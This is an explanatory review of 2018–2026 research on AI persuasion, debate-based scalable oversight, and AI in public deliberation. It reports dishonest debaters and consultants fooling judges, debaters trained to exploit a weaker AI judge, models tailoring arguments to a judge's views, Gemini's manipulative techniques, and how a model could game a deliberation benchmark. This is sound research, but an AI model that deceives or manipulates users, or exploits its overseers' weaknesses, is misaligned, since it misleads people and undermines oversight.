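*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a good persuader has to work out what the listener knows and wants. In its game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, so there are nine facts in all, four of which the listener lacks.

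The listener is missing four facts. Learning two of them would lead the listener to the persuader's preferred proposal, but learning all four would lead to a different one. The persuader can win against a perfectly rational listener only by revealing the right two facts and withholding others, so an assistant that shared all the evidence would always lose.

The researchers compared human persuaders with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to ask. The listener was a rational computer program, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person choosing by their own values. The table shows how often the persuader won.

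| Listener | o3, had to ask | People, had to ask | o3, could see | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 won 66% of its games overall against people with their own values, while human persuaders won 45%. The comparison includes 41 games for o3 and 105 for human persuaders, after the researchers excluded more than half of all the games they collected. Most of o3's lead came from the 18 games in which it could see the listener's values. When persuaders had to ask about those values, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

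In those games, o3 revealed 5.1 facts on average and asked 0.6 questions about what the listener knew or wanted. Human persuaders revealed 2.6 facts and asked 1.3 questions. The researchers also calculated that their rational program, reading the same messages, would have given o3 a win in only 12% of all its games with these listeners. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 did well by disclosing a lot, without working out what each listener needed to hear. This is plausible and fits the British finding that the number of claims predicts persuasion, but the experiment did not vary how much o3 disclosed.

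Some of the wins may also mean that the persuader found a proposal that suited both sides. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person could accept the persuader's choice without being worse off. Among the people with assigned values, 19% made a choice that was better for them than the program's would have been, and none made a worse one.

### Following a belief turn by turn

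In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message instead of only at the start and end. They collected 255 completed rounds in which GPT-5 tried to persuade human participants. They defined success as movement towards the side GPT-5 had to argue.

The researchers sorted 84 of the belief records into two groups. In the first, 44 people moved by about 4 points on average. The other 40 people moved mostly early in the conversation, then drifted partway back, for a net change of about 44 points. The average across both groups is 23 points, which isn't typical of either.

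With records like these, a researcher can read the message that came just before a jump. A drawback of repeating the question is that people may try to stay consistent with their last answer. The team also labelled GPT-5's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. Those labels don't separate fair from unfair methods, since citing a relevant expert and inventing one are both appeals to authority.

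### A good explanation and a good trick get the same score

Suppose a homeowner's confidence that a heat pump can warm a house in freezing weather is 40 out of 100. One assistant explains that air at −10°C still contains heat, which a colder refrigerant can absorb. Another says that all the neighbours have already switched and that the offer ends tonight. If the homeowner's confidence rises to 65 after either conversation, a benchmark that measures only this change gives both assistants 25 points.

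Scoring accuracy can't tell the two cases apart because the claim is true, and asking about the user's belief after every message can't either if the two beliefs rise at the same pace. As with the flat-Earth user, the test needs a new question, such as whether the heat pump would still work at −15°C.

The problem gets worse when the score is used as a training reward. A model rewarded equally for explanation and manipulation will drift towards whichever works more reliably, and inventing a deadline is much easier than writing an explanation the user can follow.

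The most direct remedy is to add a second score for the means used, as in the DeepMind study, but this can penalise only the tricks on its list. DeliberationBench instead compares a model's influence with how opinions change when citizens deliberate. The proposal game could also be used to score candour, though its designers did not do this. All nine facts in the game are known, so it is possible to count exactly what a persuader withheld. This would not work in an open conversation about a topic such as heat pumps, where nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts.

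### Whether simulated listeners behave like people

A benchmark with a simulated listener is useful for comparing models only if persuaders rank roughly the same with that listener as with people. The rankings clearly differed in the proposal game when persuaders had to ask what the listener wanted. Humans were far better than o3 at persuading the rational program, but o3 was at least as good as humans at persuading human listeners.

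Language models make different mistakes as listeners. In the tests by Cheng and You, a model's persuasion score depended much more on which model was listening than on how well it argued. The average effect of one round with DeepSeek-R1 was 0.23 points on a Llama listener and 1.48 on a Mistral one. With the Llama listener held fixed, the best and worst persuaders differed by only 0.22 points.

The belief-tracing team tested a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. It moved ordinary language-model listeners further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the listener by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. When the team compared six persuaders, the repeater came first with one such listener and second with another, ahead of most of the leading models. A developer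 who trained a model against these listeners could end up teaching it to repeat itself.

Moore and colleagues built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs whose probabilities change after each message. It ranked the repeater last. A language model that judged the transcripts gave it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for ordinary simulated listeners. But when the team used it to reproduce what particular people had come to believe, its average error was 0.143, only slightly below the ordinary listeners' 0.145, and the test covered only one topic.

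Models can also read a finished conversation and predict how far the person's belief moved. On the Puppet conversations, predictions from four older models had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes. The best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o's predictions were too low on average, while those from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama were too high, so the same correction would not work for all of them.

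Simulated listeners may also change the persuader's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Some of the increase may have come from harsher prompts, which the researchers could use because no real person would see the replies. Simulations are still a cheap way to find out what a model will say, but they are much less reliable for estimating how its replies will affect people.

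Newer models still don't accurately simulate how users object. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations with ChatGPT and had models write the user's next message. Real users objected to 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna objected to 27.1% of each kind. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected a claim made by the user it was playing. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators reacted to disagreement more like real users, but they objected too often.

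Huang used language models to label the messages and measured objections rather than changes in belief. If simulated users also resist false claims better than real people do, a benchmark that uses them will understate the danger of a deceptive assistant.

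## Experiments with AI debate and a judge

In a debate protocol, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each AI can point out flaws in the other's argument that a judge who heard only one side would have to find alone. Researchers measure how often the judge picks the right answer, not how much anyone's beliefs change.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. It works like this:

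1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. That AI wins and the other loses, so training pushes each one to raise its own chance of winning.

In one example of AI debate, someone asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each AI has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer.

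The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a lying AI will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and honesty becomes the best way to win. Irving and colleagues said only experiments could settle whether the assumption was true, and worried that judges might keep a false belief whatever the honest side argued. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) added that the assumption might fail for statements that are hard to fact-check, and that people might misjudge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

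In theory, a judge who can check only one small step can still settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and Bob disputes it. Alice must then say how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two figures is wrong, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 rounds of halving, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

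Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest AI and a lying one each chose three of the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest AI 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs some evidence of this kind, since debating how a coin landed isn't useful if the judge never sees the coin.

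### One adviser and no opponent

To find out what the opponent contributes to a debate, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer to a judge, who can ask questions. The researchers assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

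Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an ordinary assistant talking to one user is in the consultant's position. The main difference is that the assistant usually chooses which answer to defend. The AIs that out-persuaded champion human debaters were also in the consultant's position, since each listener heard from only one persuader.

### Questions about stories the judge could not read

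Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

The judges stated a probability for each answer and received a score of

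log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a consultancy. In consultancies, they were right more often than chance, but they lost so many points through confident mistakes and long conversations that they would have scored better by stopping at 50%. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

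Debate no longer had an advantage when GPT-4 wrote the arguments. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from a later version, GPT-4-Turbo, by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the most persuasive one.

| Who argued and who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
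|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, models judged (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one, while among consultants it mostly helped those defending wrong answers.

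Shorter debates on the same kind of question had failed to help judges in 2022. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the 2023 team credited its success to longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story at all, and letting judges ask questions. Letting judges ask questions seems not to matter much, because Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could.

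Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

### What the hidden text and the assigned answer do to the results

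Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions and weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat having the judge answer alone. On questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

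When the text is hidden, the judge starts with almost no evidence, and each debater has a reason to show passages that the other would rather leave out. Much of the gain from debate therefore comes from finding evidence. Judges who could read the whole article did better, so debate was an imperfect substitute for reading it. When nothing is hidden, the judge needs help with the reasoning, but a judge who can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is sound.

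The comparison with consultancy is flattering to debate for a different reason. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge with probability p, whichever answer it defends, and defends the right answer with probability r. The judge's accuracy is then

r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

If researchers assign the consultant's answer by coin toss, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, and the judge's accuracy is 50% however persuasive the consultant is. If the consultant chooses its own answer, is right 84% of the time, and convinces the judge 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the judge will be right about 77% of the time. The judge's accuracy rises because the consultant is right more often, even though the judge is no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

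Kenton and colleagues also tested this free choice, which they called open consultancy. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, their consultant picked the right answer 84% of the time, and the judge found it just as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices but a little more likely to reject right ones. On the hidden-article questions, where the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent. A user who wants the right answer from a reliable assistant may therefore do best to trust it, since an opponent helps most when the assistant is wrong.

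### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) removed the requirement to argue an assigned side. One AI, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A second run of the same model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the proposer, and in another version it saw only the solution, without any arguments.

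The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right solutions and how well they identify wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column below comes from a review of the debate transcripts and shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| AI that argued and AI that judged | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Verdicts checked |
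|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer. With the critic's help, the judge came within three points of the critic's score. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had heard without testing it. In consultancy, the gpt-oss judge had checked 82% of its correct verdicts, so hearing a critic seems to have made it less careful.

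Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the Qwen gain of 14 points fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. But their finding that the critic's first statement produced nearly all the benefit, while later rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing, is useful for designing assistants. On the coding problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, because more advocacy did not give the judge the independent check it needed.

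### People corrected themselves more reliably than models did

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reported five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with model judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated one pair of statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

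Participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give and had more room to improve. After the conversations, the two groups were about nine points apart, a gap that could easily be luck with roughly a hundred people in each experiment.

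Participants who had read a debate were more often right when they were confident. Overall, 61.3% of their answers were correct, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. These figures include participants who went on to discuss the debate in groups. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

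The results for model judges are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also instructed some judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%.

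Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts that were new to the human judges. The instructions may also have confused the models by telling them to stay in character but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A company that wants to replace human judges with cheap models can't assume that results from people will also hold for models.

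Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Arguing for what a model already holds

Most debate experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, but a debater may sincerely believe a wrong answer, leaving no lie to detect. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from being wrong by using questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its view. They dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145 questions.

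Every model was more persuasive when it argued for the view it already held, in both debates and consultancies. This fits the assumption that lying is harder, but the judge's own views could also explain it. The only judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which picked the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, regardless of which model was arguing. If models from different companies tend to share moral views, a debater arguing for its own view was often arguing for the judge's as well.

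When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a model and asked the model which side it wanted to defend, it often switched to the judge's side. Another model compared individual arguments and rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant than those that supported it. A polished argument therefore doesn't show that the assistant would give the same answer to someone else.

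### Checks that a false claim would probably fail

A user can test an assistant's claims without an opposing AI. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed treating the conversation as an interactive proof, a computer science idea in which a powerful prover (here, the assistant) tries to convince a much weaker verifier (the user). The user picks something to check, the assistant supplies the details, and the user does the check. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. This arrangement suits people if, as Mercier and Sperber argue, they are better at judging other people's arguments than their own.

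A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however cleverly the assistant answers. Suppose an assistant has multiplied two large tables of numbers. The user can test the product by multiplying each side of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than repeating the calculation. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so the evidence for the claim starts at 1 and doubles with each pass. If the user will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, the evidence must reach 1/0.05 = 20, which takes five passes.

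People also make mistakes when they check things. If the user carries out each check correctly with probability c, a false claim can pass with probability up to

1 − c × (1 − q)

where q is its chance of passing a check done properly. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.95, five passes are still enough. A true claim from an assistant that always answers adequately is then sure of at least a 0.95⁵ = 77% chance of acceptance. With c = 0.8, the user needs six passes, and that guarantee falls to 26%. Extra checks protect the user from false claims but create more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

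Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference organiser who checks that an AI-written timetable has no clashes. If the timetable has to meet 20 requirements and breaks only one, a random check finds the problem one time in 20. Reaching the 5% standard would take 59 random checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once. The method saves effort only when a false claim would fail a large share of its checks, or when each check is much easier than doing the whole task.

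The mathematics covers claims with a definite answer, and someone has to work out the chance of failure for each kind of task. A user who asks, "Are you sure?" gains no evidence, because a false claim can survive that question every time. The researchers also ran simulations without human participants, in which a second model played the user. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

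### What one assistant could borrow

Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord can raise the rent in March. The assistant thinks the landlord can't and quotes the clause that fixes the rent for 12 months. It adds that clause 9 allows an increase after major repairs, which is the landlord's best argument. Clause 9 also requires written notice of the repairs, so the assistant suggests that the tenant check for one. If the tenant finds a notice, the assistant's answer is probably wrong.

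That reply states the strongest counter-argument, quotes a source the tenant can check, and offers a test. The experiments give some support to each of these practices, though none tested an assistant that did all three.

The case for including a counter-argument comes mainly from Elasky and colleagues, who found that a single critique could provide most of the benefit of a debate. But their critic had no stake in the answer. An assistant asked to criticise its own answer may produce a weak objection that makes the answer look stronger. A developer could instead use a separate run of the same model, as in the experiments, and tell it to look for errors.

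Quotations help because the user can check them without trusting the assistant. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater in their experiment could have invented a different story. But genuine quotations are not enough. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more text per round than debaters did, yet the dishonest consultants still fooled the judge 40% of the time by choosing what to show. The tenant is better protected than those judges because the tenant has the lease at home and can read the clauses the assistant left out.

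A test is useful only if its result depends on who is right. Checking that the lease lasts 12 months would not help the tenant decide who is right, since both sides agree that it does. Looking for the notice could prove the assistant wrong, and the tenant can do it without knowing any law.

### Right verdicts without understanding

Judges in these experiments choose between two answers, so they can be right half the time by guessing. They can also be right for reasons unrelated to the question. When GPT-4 was the consultant, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time if it was defending the wrong answer and 74% if it was defending the right one, probably because they had learned to recognise a clumsy lie. The researchers had already hidden how long each human debater spent writing, because dishonest debaters often took longer, and a judge who noticed the delay could have picked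 the right answer without understanding the story.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 work includes a test that comes closer to measuring understanding. After a debate on one part of a topic, they asked some participants about a different part. For example, someone who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the margin of error ran from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no real gain.

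Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret. A participant who learned only that supersonic airliners once carried passengers could work out that the flight was probably commercial. They would have corrected a false belief and applied the correction to a new question, which is more than judges have to do in most of these experiments. But they might still not know why airlines stopped flying such planes, or what would have to change for a new one to succeed.

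## Studies of AI in public deliberation

Researchers can tell whether a judge chose correctly in a debate only if they know the right answer. They have no such answer for questions like whether a country should tax wealth or lower the voting age. For these questions, some researchers study how people came to change their opinions, and compare an AI's influence with that of a discussion most people would call fair.

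### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes it, organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them educational materials vetted for balance. The participants discuss the issue in small groups of people with differing views and question experts who disagree with one another. A second survey then measures how far their opinions have moved. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls.

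Public deliberation aims to find out what the public would think if people had the time and resources to study an issue. Average opinions often shift substantially, and participants learn facts. Opposing sides can also move closer together on complicated policy questions.

The main attraction of using these polls as a standard is that people who disagree about, for example, a wealth tax can still agree that hearing both sides is a fair way to make up one's mind. The format also guards against selective disclosure, because if an expert leaves out an inconvenient study, a rival expert has every reason to mention it. The protection is incomplete because someone still has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can make that choice without a point of view.

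*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains Fishkin's "trilemma": mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. Deliberative polls like this one give up mass participation. An AI assistant can talk with millions of people, so it matters whether its conversations have an effect similar to a poll's.

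### Chatting compared with deliberating

Hewitt and colleagues built their benchmark from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The polls supplied 65 proposals on 12 topics, including a wealth tax, new nuclear plants and ranked-choice voting, and the change in average support for each proposal. More than half of the proposals concern chatbots, because one of the polls was Meta's Community Forum on generative AI. The other three were from the America in One Room series.

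The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with a model and rated the proposals again. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V3.1. A quarter of the participants served as a control group and talked about travel instead.

Unlike the experiments on instructed persuasion, *DeliberationBench* (2026) did not tell the models to argue for anything. According to its supplement, the only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker. A ready-made opening message, which participants could edit, asked the model to act as a discussion partner. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

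About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These averages count movement in either direction and include ordinary variation in people's answers.

For the main test, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal after the chats with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chats too. This association was statistically significant for both the America in One Room questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). There was no sign of an association in the travel group.

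The six models influenced opinion in much the same way, although participants liked some far more than others. They found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. A developer who looked only at ratings would therefore learn little about how a model affected users' opinions.

### The same average with a wider spread

Two groups can shift by the same average amount and end up quite different. Suppose two Democrats rate a proposal 6 and 8, and two Republicans rate it 2 and 4. The overall average is 5, and the party averages are 4 points apart.

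| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Distance between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6, 8 | 2, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| After a discussion that brings people together | 7, 8 | 4, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| After a discussion that drives them apart | 8, 9 | 2, 5 | 6 | 5 |

A comparison of averages scores the two discussions equally, since each raises support by one point.

The real differences were much smaller than these. On the America in One Room questions, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 after the chats, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. On the chatbot questions, it rose by 0.10. But the rise was not clearly larger than the rise in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the policy conversations may not have caused it.

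The polls and the chats with the models differed more clearly in their effect on the distance between Democrats and Republicans. That distance shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats, where the estimated rise of 0.03 points was well within chance.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible cause of the difference, though they did not test it. A simpler possibility is that someone chatting alone never meets a person from the other side, and reading a fair summary of an opposing view may not have the same effect as spending an hour talking in person with someone who holds it.

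### What a matching result says about the process

Hewitt and colleagues treat a match with the polls as initial evidence that a model's influence is broadly desirable. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a bad model would also match. If a model that informs people matches the polls 80% of the time, and one that steers them for its maker's benefit matches 20% of the time, a match quadruples the odds that the model informs people rather than steers them.

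If developers train both models to match the polls, both will match nearly every time. The likelihood ratio will then fall to about 1, and the result will no longer distinguish the models. A model could score perfectly by looking up each poll's result and telling users that sensible people had already accepted it, without giving them any reason to reconsider their views.

This is a good reason to heed the researchers' warning that developers should not use the benchmark as a training target. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a model may reach the same results in a very different way, and that some kinds of influence might be better than a poll's. Accuracy also can't settle the question of legitimacy, since a program that predicted every jury's verdict would still not have given anyone a trial.

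A mismatch with the poll doesn't prove manipulation, because new evidence may have appeared since then. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed. They recommend investigating large mismatches individually, especially any that would benefit the company behind the model. The chatbot proposals suit that check well. One concerns whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise conversations, and a developer could profit if its model made users more comfortable with that.

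All the participants were American, and Hewitt and colleagues note that the idea of deliberation behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. Keeping the benchmark current will also require new polls, which are expensive. Using models to simulate citizens would be cheaper, but *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that they are poor substitutes. The models argued, answered one another and often changed position. However, even with real respondents' profiles, they failed to reproduce a real panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

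### Whether people know more afterwards

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured learning, which a shift in support for a wealth tax doesn't show. In the study, 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed without research.

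Researching with either tool increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes instead of 20. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey similarly found in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety that people learned more with ChatGPT than with no outside help, but not substantially more than with Google.

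In the British experiment, researching the topics also moved people towards progressive views, and those who used a search engine moved just as far as those who used a chatbot. If Luettgau and colleagues had tested only chatbots, the shift could easily have looked like political steering by the models. The information itself may favour progressive views on these topics, or search results and models may share a slant, since both draw heavily on the web.

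In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and participants' knowledge rose as much as with the ordinary version. But the researchers chose the persuasive model's side at random, so it could have pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged. The result is therefore less reassuring than the UK's AI Security Institute, where most of the team worked, suggests, and it doesn't conflict with the experiments in which models argued people into conspiracy theories.

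The comparison with search is also becoming outdated. The chatbots mostly lacked web access, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Still, people are using chatbots for information relevant to their vote. Luettgau and colleagues estimate, from a survey taken just after the July 2024 general election, that 13% of eligible UK voters had done so.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

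In those experiments each person was alone with a machine. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine works with groups instead, acting as a mediator that tries to put into words what the members can all accept. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. A round on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 takes about 15 minutes:

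1. Each member privately writes a paragraph with an opinion and usually some reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the leading drafts to the group.
5. Members rank those drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
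6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and members rank again.

Members preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, they preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions that ignored them, so the effort of writing criticisms doesn't explain the preference.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 six-person groups as a mediator and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%, a modest lead over amateurs in a comparison that left out the criticism stage. The machine also wrote longer statements (126 words on average against 105), though people still agreed with them more once the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's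 statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what members had written.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers score a group's agreement as 60 points if 80% of its members agree with a proposal and 20% disagree. This score rose by about eight points on average. It did not change among people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a group had preferred the human mediator's statement, so a good mediator, human or AI, may be enough to reduce division.

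The system looked for agreement but still included dissenting views. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a measured weight of 29% in the text of the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. Members' own opinions nevertheless drifted towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that statements leaning to one side had caused the shifts, which counts against the simplest form of steering.

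The Habermas Machine does not supply evidence. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The assembly had no fact-finding stage and heard no experts. If all five members of a group had held the same mistaken belief about asylum, the machine could not have corrected it. In a sample information sheet for the system, *Democratic AI is Possible* states that the machine "does not inform participants" and that organisers need separate tools to do so.

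### Whether agreement is the right goal

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a deeper objection from Volpe, that a system optimised for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not argue that people should discuss things in order to reach consensus. A group can agree on a statement because it is right, fair to everyone, or too vague to reject. The machine's second model predicts members' preferences, so all three kinds of statement could do well. However, the outside raters found the statements clear, so vagueness is probably not the main reason for their success.

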